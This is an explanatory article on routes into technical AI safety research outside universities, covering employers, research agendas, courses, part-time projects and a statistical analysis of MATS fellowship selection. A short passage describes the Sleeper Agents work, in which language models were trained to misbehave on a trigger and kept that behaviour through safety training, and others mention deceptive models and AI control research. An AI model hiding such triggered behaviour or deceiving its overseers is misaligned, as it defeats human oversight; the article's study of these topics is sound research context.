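# Entering technical AI safety research outside academia: routes, mentorship and the choice of a research agenda

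## What technical AI safety research is and who does it outside universities

Technical AI safety is research on methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for detecting when they do not. Policy work, which deals with laws, standards and institutions, is a separate field with its own careers. A technical researcher might train a language model to hide an unwanted behavior and then check whether a new test detects it, or try to prove that a certain kind of algorithm will ask a human before doing anything irreversible. Much of this work stems from concern about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not want, possibly through plans that leave people less able to stop it. Researchers also work on misuse, in which a system does what its user asks and the user intends harm.

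Most people who lead this research hold a doctorate, but many who do it don't. Since about 2018, courses, fellowships and grants have been set up to bring them in from outside universities. The evidence is patchy on three questions that matter to newcomers taking this route: how people get in, who (if anyone) teaches them to find their own research questions, and what they gain or lose by settling early on one line of research.

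*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, places the daily work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, people run experiments on current machine-learning systems, which mostly means programming. At the theoretical end, they look for properties that a safe algorithm ought to have, then try to prove that some algorithm has them. In both kinds of work, research leads choose and direct projects, and research contributors carry them out. Charlie Rogers-Smith made the same distinction between leads and contributors in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), because it corresponded to who had a doctorate. At the time, DeepMind required a doctorate for its Research Scientists but not for its Research Engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave everyone the same title, but most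 of the people choosing projects there also had PhDs.

### Who employs the researchers

The most visible employers are AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all have safety teams. Non-profit institutes usually have a narrower focus: METR measures whether models have dangerous capabilities, Redwood Research works on keeping a model from causing harm even if it is unsafe, and the Alignment Research Center does theoretical research. Governments entered the field more recently. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about 50 people working on technical safety by 2025. Independent researchers live on grants or savings and have no employer or formal supervisor. John Wentworth, who studies whether different minds would arrive at the same basic concepts, was working independently in 2022.

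Low pay rarely deters people who get hired. 80,000 Hours reports that even the non-profits pay competitively, and for comparison cites the median software engineer's pay in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, which was $222,000. University posts probably pay less.

The jobs are concentrated in a few cities, mainly in the Bay Area and London. The route outside universities depends on private donors more than the people taking it may notice. China lacks such donors, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) describes talented graduates in Beijing who would gladly work on safety full-time but have almost no options beyond an underfunded PhD track and a handful of jobs. The article attributes this mainly to a shortage of money, since Chinese rules on philanthropy make independent organisations hard to fund.

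### How many people do it

There is no census of technical AI safety researchers, but 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022. The fullest later tally, from September 2025, was about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) at 67 active organisations, including university groups. Its compiler searched for organisations, then used their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people at each did safety research.

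Some of the guesses were far from accurate. The compiler estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 10 people, but a member of the centre counted 18. The compiler also left out several Chinese groups and all researchers who do relevant work without calling it safety.

The tally is probably far too low for the big companies, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for their own numbers and got none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm. Its staff searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 people in safety-related work, 119 of them at Anthropic, among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson's column with these figures ran in Mint in March 2026 as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they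 claim to?* Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, where a company pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low, but declined to supply better ones.

Replacing the tally's 85 for those companies with Glass.ai's 373 gives a total of roughly 900, on a looser definition of safety work. The 2025 tally included organisations that the 2022 tally had missed, and it may also have missed some, so the true figure could plausibly be somewhat above 1,000. Either way, the field is small, and only a fraction of its members are senior enough to supervise a beginner.

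### Research agendas and the assumptions under them

A research agenda is a linked set of research problems with an argument that solving them would reduce a stated risk from AI, which distinguishes it from a topic. Newcomers tend to see agendas indirectly, through lists of projects they can apply to join. Garg collected such lists from four programmes for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, after months of mostly unsuccessful applications. He treats each project as a senior researcher's bet, from which an applicant can sometimes guess the underlying agenda.

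Interpretability is probably the best known agenda. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, without anyone specifying what each one is for. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the network's internal activity that a person can name. One method, dictionary learning, breaks the activity of many neurons into a larger set of simpler features. Another uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its internal activity, such as whether it is about to misbehave. Proponents argue that a deceptive model could give faultless answers, so people need evidence besides those answers.

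Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot check themselves. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, so when the output is too hard to judge, training rewards whatever looks right to the judges. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. Anthropic listed scalable oversight as a research area when it advertised its first fellowship, and pointed applicants to an earlier experiment in which debate between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers.

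Agent foundations is the most mathematical of the well-known agendas. Its researchers want a theory of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Scott Garrabrant's work on logical induction, for example, concerns how such a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The agenda was long based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that moved from technical research to advocacy in 2024. In the 2025 tally, eight people remained at three small organisations devoted to agent foundations, compared with about 120 people in interpretability, including everyone counted at Anthropic.

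Scalable oversight and agent foundations rest on conflicting views of what makes AI systems dangerous. Oversight researchers worry mainly about the training signal. If judges could reliably tell good work from bad, training would push a system towards good behaviour, and each generation of systems could help people judge the next. Many people in agent foundations think the danger lies in the goals a system ends up with. Two systems might give identical, correctly judged answers throughout training but pursue different goals, and the difference would show only in a situation that training never covered. On this view, better judging doesn't solve the problem, and researchers need a theory of goals first.

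*Sleeper Agents*, another paper that Anthropic shared with its applicants, describes language models that researchers trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. The misbehaviour survived standard safety training, which counts against the view that good feedback will remove a model's hidden tendencies. But the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the result leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce it. Oversight researchers can also reply that a theory of idealised reasoners may never apply to the neural networks that companies build. The dispute is unresolved, and 80,000 Hours warns that people in the field sometimes think a rival's strategy will increase the risk.

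Independent thinking matters here because a newcomer can become skilled in either agenda without ever examining its assumption. It means forming one's own reasoned judgement of which problems matter, and being able to drop an agenda when the reasons for it fail. Deference means adopting another person's conclusion because of who they are, without checking the argument. Some deference is sensible for a beginner. Rogers-Smith tells students to work on whatever their supervisor finds interesting, because students who pursue their own ideas at that stage usually get little mentoring. He adds that an early project need not help with alignment at all. He thinks forming one's own views becomes important once a person controls the direction of their work. That point is much less clear on a six-month fellowship than on a five-year degree.

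### What a doctorate supplies

A doctoral student gets much more than a degree. The student is paid for several years, during which a project can fail without ending a career. A supervisor reads drafts, spots dead ends, later writes references, and can suggest a first problem small enough to finish, which is hard for a beginner to choose alone. Other students work nearby on similar things, and the graduate leaves with a credential that strangers recognise. Anyone working outside academia has to find a substitute for each of these or do without.

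Rogers-Smith considers the supervisor the most important factor. He thinks people become good research leads through mentorship from a great researcher and practice in a good environment, which they find most often in a PhD and sometimes in industry. There they develop research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and which approaches will probably work. He suspects this explains why most leads have doctorates, even at organisations that do not require them. Selection could also explain some of this, since top programmes admit people who have already begun to succeed at research. He roughly estimated that a decent chance of getting into a top-20 machine-learning programme required a first-author workshop paper and something like a third-author paper at a major conference.

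In April 2022, he could name ten people without doctorates who were working as research leads and whom he thought clearly worth funding. He also thought several of them might do much better work in five years if they did a PhD instead.

His arguments against the degree are the lower pay, the risk of getting stuck with a topic one no longer believes in, the misery of unstructured work for people it does not suit, and the time it takes. If artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is five years off, a student who starts now will probably finish too late to contribute, but the delay matters much less if it is fifteen years off. He wrote that in 2022. Forecasts have moved since and still disagree widely, so the timing argument is stronger for some readers than for others. But he thought timelines were a smaller disagreement than whether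 a PhD in machine learning trains the kind of taste that safety research needs.

### How the outside route developed

For most of the 2010s, the substitutes were limited. An interested person read essays on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk, worked through MIRI's papers alone, and with luck got into a workshop. This provided ideas and some peers, but little supervision and no credential that an employer outside the AI safety community would recognise.

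AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and put newcomers into small teams, each with a research project. MATS followed in late 2021, originally as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, and paired each participant with an experienced researcher. Rogers-Smith recommended it the next year as "a structured way to absorb someone's worldview" and as a way for people to test whether conceptual research suited them. However, participants who absorb a mentor's worldview might also begin to defer to that mentor.

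The companies then began to run their own programmes. In 2024 Anthropic announced a pilot of its Fellows Program, in which 10 to 15 people, mainly in mid-career, would work full-time for six months. It planned for the first fellows to start in March 2025. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company concluded that capable engineers and scientists could do useful safety work on their first attempt, given mentoring and funding.

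By November 2026 there were enough of these programmes to need a directory. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists those that are free and open to outsiders, many of which pay a stipend. According to the directory, most state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. The programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and many of the windows for the coming winter had closed by October.

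## First steps: courses, skills training and part-time projects

Before applying for a full-time fellowship, newcomers usually spend some months on a reading course, some engineering practice and perhaps a research project in the evenings. People in the field call all of this "upskilling", but it covers several different skills, including understanding the case for worrying about AI, training models, and deciding what an experiment should test. People can have one of these skills without the others. For example, someone who trains models for a living may never have had to decide what an experiment should test.

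### Learning the arguments

BlueDot Impact, a London-based non-profit founded in 2022, runs free online courses that many people take first. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread evenly over six weeks or six days. For each of the six units, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join a two-hour video call of about eight people led by an AI safety expert. The units cover interpretability, scalable oversight, how developers train models to follow human preferences, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

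Applicants need to know roughly how language model training works, and BlueDot thinks its two-hour introduction covers enough. BlueDot aims the course at researchers, engineers and strong students but tells others to apply too. Admission is selective, and the course page doesn't give an acceptance rate.

In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who had already read some of the literature describes discovering whole parts of the field and coming away with a working overview of them. The unit on interpretability changed what the engineer was working on. That seems about what to expect from 30 hours of reading and discussion. Not everyone finished an earlier BlueDot course. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports 67% attendance at its eighth session, and half the participants completed the project that was then part of it.

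Graduates get a certificate, and BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of them "land impactful roles" within six months of a course, but it doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it counted. The figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's claim that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well, since a quarter of 10,000 is 2,500. Perhaps the 25% covers only recent graduates or survey respondents. People who sign up for such a course are often already trying to change jobs, so the figure is weak evidence of the course's effect.

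### Learning the engineering

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, teaches the programming behind empirical safety research. It is full-time and in person, in a London office that several safety organisations share. ARENA ran its eighth course in May and June 2026. In an optional first week, participants revised neural networks and PyTorch, a software library for building them. They then spent a week each on:

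- transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which they built from scratch and then took apart to see how it worked
- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards
- evaluations, including how to build them
- a small project of their own.

A typical day at ARENA begins with a morning lecture, then participants work through coding exercises in pairs and ask a teaching assistant for help when they get stuck. At least two guest speakers a week came from places such as Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Participants get a lot of contact with experienced people, but most of it concerns exercises that already have answers. For the final project, ARENA encourages participants to replicate the results of a published paper, but it will also support a well-defined idea of their own.

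ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend, and anyone with a job needs about five weeks of leave. Admission is also competitive. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview, and the staff look for skill in Python and signs that a person will go into safety rather than general AI development. For the eighth course 571 people applied, up from about 370 for the seventh, and 27 started. ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so it accepted 5 or 6% of applicants. Of the 26 who finished, 12 had a doctorate or were studying for one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. Only one was employed as a software engineer on joining. ARENA does not consider itself a true entry-level programme, and the participants' backgrounds support this. ML4Good runs nine-day camps for about 20 people, but it also looks for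 applicants who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

All 26 finishers rated their own skills at the start and end. On a ten-point scale, the average rose from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluations and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. Self-ratings can rise with confidence alone, so someone deciding whether to apply may learn more from the participants' estimates of how long the material would have taken them on their own. These averaged 9.6 weeks for the whole five-week course, 3.3 weeks for the week on reinforcement learning and only 1.3 weeks for the week on evaluations. A person could therefore learn the evaluations material at home and lose little time.

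There is less evidence that the course leads to jobs. Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when it ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were in the building. ARENA published these figures soon after the course, so more participants may have found jobs since.

ARENA's exercises are free online, and it runs a Slack group for people working through them alone. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* lists them among 67 resources, along with video courses on building neural networks and long lists of unsolved problems in evaluations and interpretability. Self-study has no admissions process, but without a deadline it can be hard to keep going. One ARENA participant thought the main benefit of attending was having the structure and motivation to do the work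 at all, more than doing it faster.

### Doing research part-time

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of remote, unpaid work. It offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026, up from about 80 the previous autumn, though many are in policy and some are now in biosecurity. Undergraduates, doctoral students and working professionals can all apply, and according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, many of those accepted have no research experience. Participants choose their hours, between 5 and 20 a week, and present their results at an online Demo Day attended by safety organisations. SPAR claims that most projects lead to published papers or preprints co-authored by participants.

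The mentors supply the research questions. SPAR advertises the programme to mentors as a way to advance their own research agendas, and typically looks for people with about as much experience as a late doctoral student or a MATS participant. Mentors commit two to ten hours a week to the whole project. In earlier guidance, SPAR expected them to meet each newcomer individually every week or two. Participants therefore learn how to carry out research, with regular criticism, on a question that their mentor has already judged worth asking.

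Mentors also choose their own teams, so the odds vary a great deal. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Of people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place somewhere, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying widely probably helps, but by less than simple arithmetic would suggest. The 13% implies a chance of roughly 9% per application, and at that rate someone who sent eight would succeed about half the time. The shortfall may arise because people's later choices suit their skills less well, or because the same weakness puts off several mentors.

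yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes applying to five SPAR projects and having two half-hour interviews, both about the project and the written answers. A rejection from all five followed. Then both interviewers got in touch, surprised, because there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and the organisers let yeedrag in. The acceptance rate for that round was about 18%.

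AI Safety Camp has a similar format, but one person proposes the research question and others join to help answer it. Its eleventh edition ran online from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects, and the organisers expected everyone to put in ten hours a week and attend a weekly meeting. Team members join a project that the organisers have already approved, and can apply to all the projects with one form. The camp also invites anyone with a project idea and "some research experience" to become a project lead. The organisers help leads turn their ideas into plans, and the leads then pick their own teams. One newcomer applied to lead a project after finding no other way into the field, and said he learned a lot just from rewriting the proposal several times.

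The drawback is that a team member's closest supervisor may have only slightly more experience than they do. However, AI Safety Camp is cheap to run. When raising money for this edition, it budgeted $40,000 for 25 projects, or $1,600 each, and would have needed $300,000 to run 40 projects with stipends. According to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, former participants have founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety. These counts don't give a success rate without the total number of participants over the years.

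BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* lets participants bring their own idea, and an expert helps them cut it down to something they can finish in 25 hours and write up publicly. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR and fixed problems in a software library for interpretability. Technical projects call for people who are comfortable coding, but others can do a written project, such as a blog post. Graduates of the technical course have priority. The expert meets the group for an hour a week, which is seven or eight minutes per person in a group of eight, though participants can also get quick feedback between meetings. BlueDot also helps with computing costs, and its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports 77 small grants, most of them for this purpose.

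Hackathons are shorter still. Apart Research runs weekend events, which it calls sprints, where teams choose a question within a set theme and submit a brief report to judges. 80,000 Hours recommends them to people looking for a first project. In a weekend, participants can try an idea and find out whether they enjoy this kind of work, but they rarely have time to discover that a promising result was a mistake, which is a large part of doing research.

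### One path: six months of evenings

Suppose a software engineer has ten hours a week free for 26 weeks, or 260 hours. She programs well but has never trained a neural network. On the 2025–26 calendar, she could have started on 17 November and finished in mid-May, as follows.

| Weeks | Work | Hours | Result | Who can turn her away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | BlueDot's technical course; ARENA's exercises on neural networks | 30 + 30 | Certificate; basic PyTorch | BlueDot |
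| 7–13 | BlueDot's project sprint; ARENA's exercises on evaluations | 25 + 45 | Public write-up | BlueDot |
| 14–26 | A SPAR project | 130 | Demo Day presentation, perhaps a co-authored preprint, a mentor who can vouch for her | Each SPAR mentor she applies to |

She would not have time for ARENA's whole curriculum. Participants estimated that it takes 9.6 weeks, which at 40 hours a week is 384 hours, more than she has for everything. Her 75 hours would cover most of the material on evaluations and the essentials of neural networks, so she would do best to apply for projects on evaluations.

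The application dates fit her schedule poorly. SPAR's applications closed on 14 January, in her ninth week, when she would be about two weeks into her own project with little to show a mentor. She could apply with the project finished if she took a week's leave in November for the intensive BlueDot course and a sprint started at the right time. AI Safety Camp would be harder to fit in because its deadline for team members was 23 November, at the end of her first week.

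The plan is most likely to fail at the SPAR application. Based on the autumn figures, even six to ten applications would give her only about a one in three chance of a place. She would hear in early February, and SPAR's organiser expected no further round until the autumn. If she were rejected, she could spend the remaining hours extending her project, replicating a paper or entering hackathons, but she would have no mentor.

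If everything went well, she would spend about 30 of the 260 hours in meetings with someone more experienced, assuming five check-ins during the sprint and an hour a week with her SPAR mentor. She would share 17 of those 30 hours with a group of about eight. By May she would have worked the equivalent of six and a half full-time weeks and could make a reasonable application to a full-time fellowship, though these are mostly more selective.

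### Where people get stuck

A clinical psychologist interviewed 14 people who had recently become involved in AI safety, most of them six to 18 months earlier. Only two had a financially stable job in the field, though many had applied for numerous fellowships and posts. Almost all found the field hard to navigate because there were too many research topics and people to follow, and nothing was organised for beginners. Almost half had nobody around them who shared their interest, and nearly half reported some anxiety or low mood about AI. They valued 80,000 Hours' career advice and a forerunner of BlueDot's courses, but both turned away many applicants. The interviewer concluded that the field had far more juniors than it could absorb. The sample probably leans towards people who were struggling, because the interviewer had asked for volunteers, mainly in one online community, to talk about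 their problems. The interviews are also a few years old, and many more programmes exist now.

Later interviews with 18 experienced professionals, who had worked for about 15 years on average, suggest that seniority doesn't solve the problem. Thirteen called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Nine did not know which credentials or experience employers cared about. One, with a decade in product development, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Many of the 18 wanted jobs in policy, operations or communications, so their difficulties may not fully apply to technical research, where replicating a paper is at least a recognisable achievement. The interviewers also spoke to people involved in hiring, some of whom said that applicants with impressive CVs had done surprisingly badly in trial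 work.

Places are also scarce for this group. Jacob reports in *Lateral Workshop Applications* that a three-day workshop for experienced professionals received more than 700 applications for its first cohort and rejected most of them, including some from people the organisers wanted but had no room for. Adding up such figures would overstate the number of people applying, though not the number of rejections, because the same person may apply to ARENA, several SPAR projects and a workshop in one winter.

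For gaining knowledge and engineering skills, I think this route is mostly open to everyone, and people can reapply to the parts that select applicants. Anyone can work through ARENA's exercises, replicate a paper or enter a hackathon. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the gap between them and those accepted can be small, and that each round brings different mentors with different needs.

It works less well for supervision, because the steps open to everyone offer the least contact with experienced researchers. Trying again also costs money. Two of the 14 newcomers said they did not know how to earn a living from AI safety, and kept going only because they had enough savings.

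## How fellowships choose among applicants

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website of 31 short reports, documents the selection of this cohort and the four before it in unusual detail. The site is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author. Someone at MATS or working for it almost certainly produced it, since it uses applications and mentors' ratings that only MATS would hold and recommends changes for the next round. The site also mentions an instruction file for Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that an AI assistant did part of the work. Some of the site's numbers conflict with each other.

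MATS has confirmed only the outline of its selection process. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors and describes admission in several stages. Its forum post for applicants also mentions reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. The number of applicants, the scoring formula and the findings on what predicted success come from the unsigned analysis.

### From application to offer

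Applicants to MATS had until 18 January to fill in a general form, which took most people one to two hours. They described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of the form. MATS used language models to remove applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and then to grade the rest against written criteria. On the empirical track, it combined the grades into one score. Applicants who did well enough could apply to streams, each a mentor or group of mentors with its own research area. The streams tested or interviewed some of them and ranked the ones they wanted, and MATS made offers from those rankings.

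MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals for all tracks together:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of the row above | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| At least one stream took an interest | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
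| Got an offer | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |

The other 63 applicants the streams had ranked went on a waiting list. More than half of all applicants dropped out between the first screen and the streams, so most rejections came before a mentor had reviewed the application.

On the empirical track, 1,683 people applied, 638 reached the streams and 107 (6.4% of applicants) got offers. On the theory track, 687 people applied and 36 (5.2%) got offers. These groups overlap because people could choose several tracks. Other parts of the analysis use a count of 791 empirical applicants at the stream stage, which includes everyone with a list of chosen streams. Streams ranked 147 empirical applicants, which is 23% of the 638 or 19% of the 791.

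### What the score rewards

MATS scored empirical applicants as follows:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's past experience relates directly to the chosen streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The real scores run from 0 to 4, but this example uses a ten-point scale for simplicity. Suppose an applicant gets 8 for research skills, 7 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. With direct experience, her score is 4.0 + 2.45 + 1.05 = 7.5. With distant experience, the research term falls to 2.4 and her score falls to 5.9.

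She can't make up the difference elsewhere, because even scores of 10 for technical execution and soft skills would bring her only to 7.4. The formula strongly favours people who have already done research close to what the streams do. An 8 for research in a distant field adds slightly less than a 5 for research in the right one. Engineering practice adds little by comparison, since an extra point for machine-learning engineering raises the score by less than 0.2. The multiplier also gives applicants a reason to choose streams near their past work, which is one source of pressure to settle on an agenda early.

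MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that the weights came from judgement. It uses data on 480 applicants to work out which weights would best have predicted whom the streams ranked. The weight on research skills rose from 0.50 to 0.57 and the weight on mathematics from 0.07 to 0.23, while the weight on machine-learning engineering fell from 0.175 to zero. However, the new weights predicted the streams' choices only slightly better than the old ones, and streams had ranked just 65 of the 480 applicants, so I wouldn't read much into the zero. The analysis also judges the weights by how well they match mentors' choices, which can be poor.

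Mentors also want different things. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that interpretability streams leaned towards research skills and mathematics, while streams on oversight and on control (limiting the harm an unsafe model can do) leaned towards software engineering and soft skills. A single formula therefore probably rejects some people a particular mentor would have wanted. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection alongside the main one. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that the main process rejected 14 of his trainees at the scoring stage, but that streams later ranked eight of them. Nanda may have ranked many of the eight himself, in which case the figure mainly reflects how his standards differ from the formula's.

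MATS also compared each applicant's ranking of AI risks with a reference ordering and scored the match out of 100. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes this as a way to check that people want to work on safety for the right reasons. It describes the screen as effective and easy to run but warns against trusting it blindly, partly because someone who has thought hard about the risks and disagrees with MATS could score as low as someone who has never thought about them.

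### What the streams looked for

Applicants to MATS could choose any number of streams and averaged eight or nine. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* covers 9,143 applicant-stream pairings, and the stream ranked the applicant in just under 3% of them. The rate varied widely, from five of about 400 applicants for Lee Sharkey, who works on interpretability, to 13 of 60 for Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations. Demski's stream was not necessarily easier to get into, because he asks for both mathematical and philosophical skill, which probably discourages casual applicants.

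The language model also generated a recommendation on each applicant for the streams. Almost everyone the streams ranked had a favourable recommendation, but so did 91% of all applicant-stream pairings. The strength of the recommendation was more informative than whether it was favourable. Streams ranked 6% of strongly recommended applicants and 2% of weakly recommended ones.

Many empirical streams gave applicants a research-taste test, in which they assessed a hypothetical line of research. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people. Streams ranked 47% of those with the top grade, 28% of those who met expectations, 21% of those just below and 12% of those well below. Another 24 people scored about as well as the top group, but graders suspected them of misusing AI tools, and streams ranked only three of them. Test results barely correlated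 with the application score, so the test measures something the score doesn't. It is still unknown whether that is research taste, because the analysis came out before mentors had rated this cohort.

Applicants could name two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that references from AI safety organisations predicted ranking most strongly. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had such a reference, compared with 7.2% of the rest. For references from academics in AI or machine learning, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. Some of the advantage must come from whatever these applicants did to earn the reference, but mentors with little time also have good reason to trust a colleague who has seen someone work.

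It's less clear that the references identify better researchers. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looks at 86 fellows in the previous cohort. Mentors rated fellows with a referee at a safety organisation slightly higher than the others, at 7.65 compared with 7.31 out of ten. But knowing the referee type did not improve predictions that already used the application reviewers' grades.

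According to the main analysis, knowing which courses and programmes applicants had taken probably did little to help select among them. The engineer in the earlier example would probably gain more from her SPAR mentor's reference than from her BlueDot certificate, provided the mentor works at a safety organisation.

### Whether the process finds good researchers

Before summer 2026, MATS applicants took a standard programming test from the company CodeSignal. yeedrag, who took it for the previous cohort, found that it mostly involved changing and reorganising existing code. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' test results with whether they were admitted and how mentors later rated them. Mentors rated each fellow's skill in the research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

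The test predicted admission fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in three successive cohorts. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Among fellows, however, coding scores had almost no relationship with mentors' overall ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort.

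This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because mentors could rate only people who had got in. Most of them had good coding scores, so their scores varied too little to explain much of the variation in their research performance. Suppose the correlation between coding scores and research performance would be 0.30 if MATS admitted everyone. If scores vary half as much among fellows as among applicants, the standard formula for this effect gives a correlation of about 0.16 among fellows. A sample of 70 fellows is too small to reliably distinguish that from zero.

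Selection can even turn a correlation negative. Applicants with poor coding scores usually needed another strength to get in, such as a good research record or long involvement in AI safety, so the weaker programmers among the fellows tend to be better at something else. This may be why fellows with higher coding scores tended to receive lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts.

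The summer 2026 application score also looks less useful within a selected group. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 across all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached the streams. Part of the drop arises because MATS had used the score to screen out applicants before they reached the streams. Low scorers therefore had almost no chance of being ranked, which inflates the 0.82.

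The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. I think the results justify ignoring small differences between good programmers, but they are little evidence of what would happen if MATS admitted people who program badly. There is also some evidence for the test. In summer 2026, MATS sent 14 people to the streams because of their excellent coding scores, although their overall scores were too low to qualify. Streams ranked five of them, or 36%, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. With only 14 people, this could easily be luck, and it would show only that the test predicts admission, which was already known.

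Using more of the application helps somewhat in predicting mentors' ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores, education and experience and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' grades. Together, these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation between fellows in mentors' ratings across the three cohorts. The analysis summarises this as at most about a quarter, although the 34% figure is higher. Each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows, so the models probably fitted some chance patterns and would do worse on new applicants.

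Some of the remaining variance may be impossible to predict from an application, because fellows had different mentors and projects and the ratings are imprecise. A mentor who rated a fellow highly on one quality usually did so on the others, which suggests that the four ratings mostly record a general impression. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 for four cohorts, even after MATS added some central review. Perhaps the change didn't improve selection, or mentors judge each cohort by what they have come to expect.

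The reviewers' grade for publication record was the most consistent predictor in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*. Higher grades were associated with higher ratings from mentors and with publishing after the fellowship. The link with later publishing is unsurprising, but the link with mentors' ratings suggests that finishing a paper teaches something useful, or at least identifies people who finish things.

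The evidence suggests that the selection process can identify many people who are unlikely to succeed, but is poor at choosing between strong applicants. Being narrowly rejected is therefore only weak evidence of whether someone could do the work.

### Applying again

About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. It attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages of selection and concludes that streams did not judge the two groups very differently.

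I don't think the numbers support that conclusion. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, 25.9% of returning applicants got a ranking, compared with 14.6% of first-timers. The advantage had shrunk from 2.4 times to 1.8 times but was still large. The two groups had similar average scores by then, so mentors must have preferred the returning applicants for reasons the score didn't capture.

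This doesn't show that applying again improves a person's chances, because people who came close the first time may be more likely to try again, and the form had no question about how far they got. Reapplicants may also have done more research in the meantime or learned to write a better application. There is no sign that MATS or its mentors hold an earlier rejection against anyone.

Applicants can now reapply sooner after a rejection. MATS moved to three fellowships a year with its autumn 2026 cohort. It had planned to finish summer decisions by early April, and the autumn deadline was 7 June, so a rejected applicant had about two months to improve their application.

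### Anthropic and other fellowships

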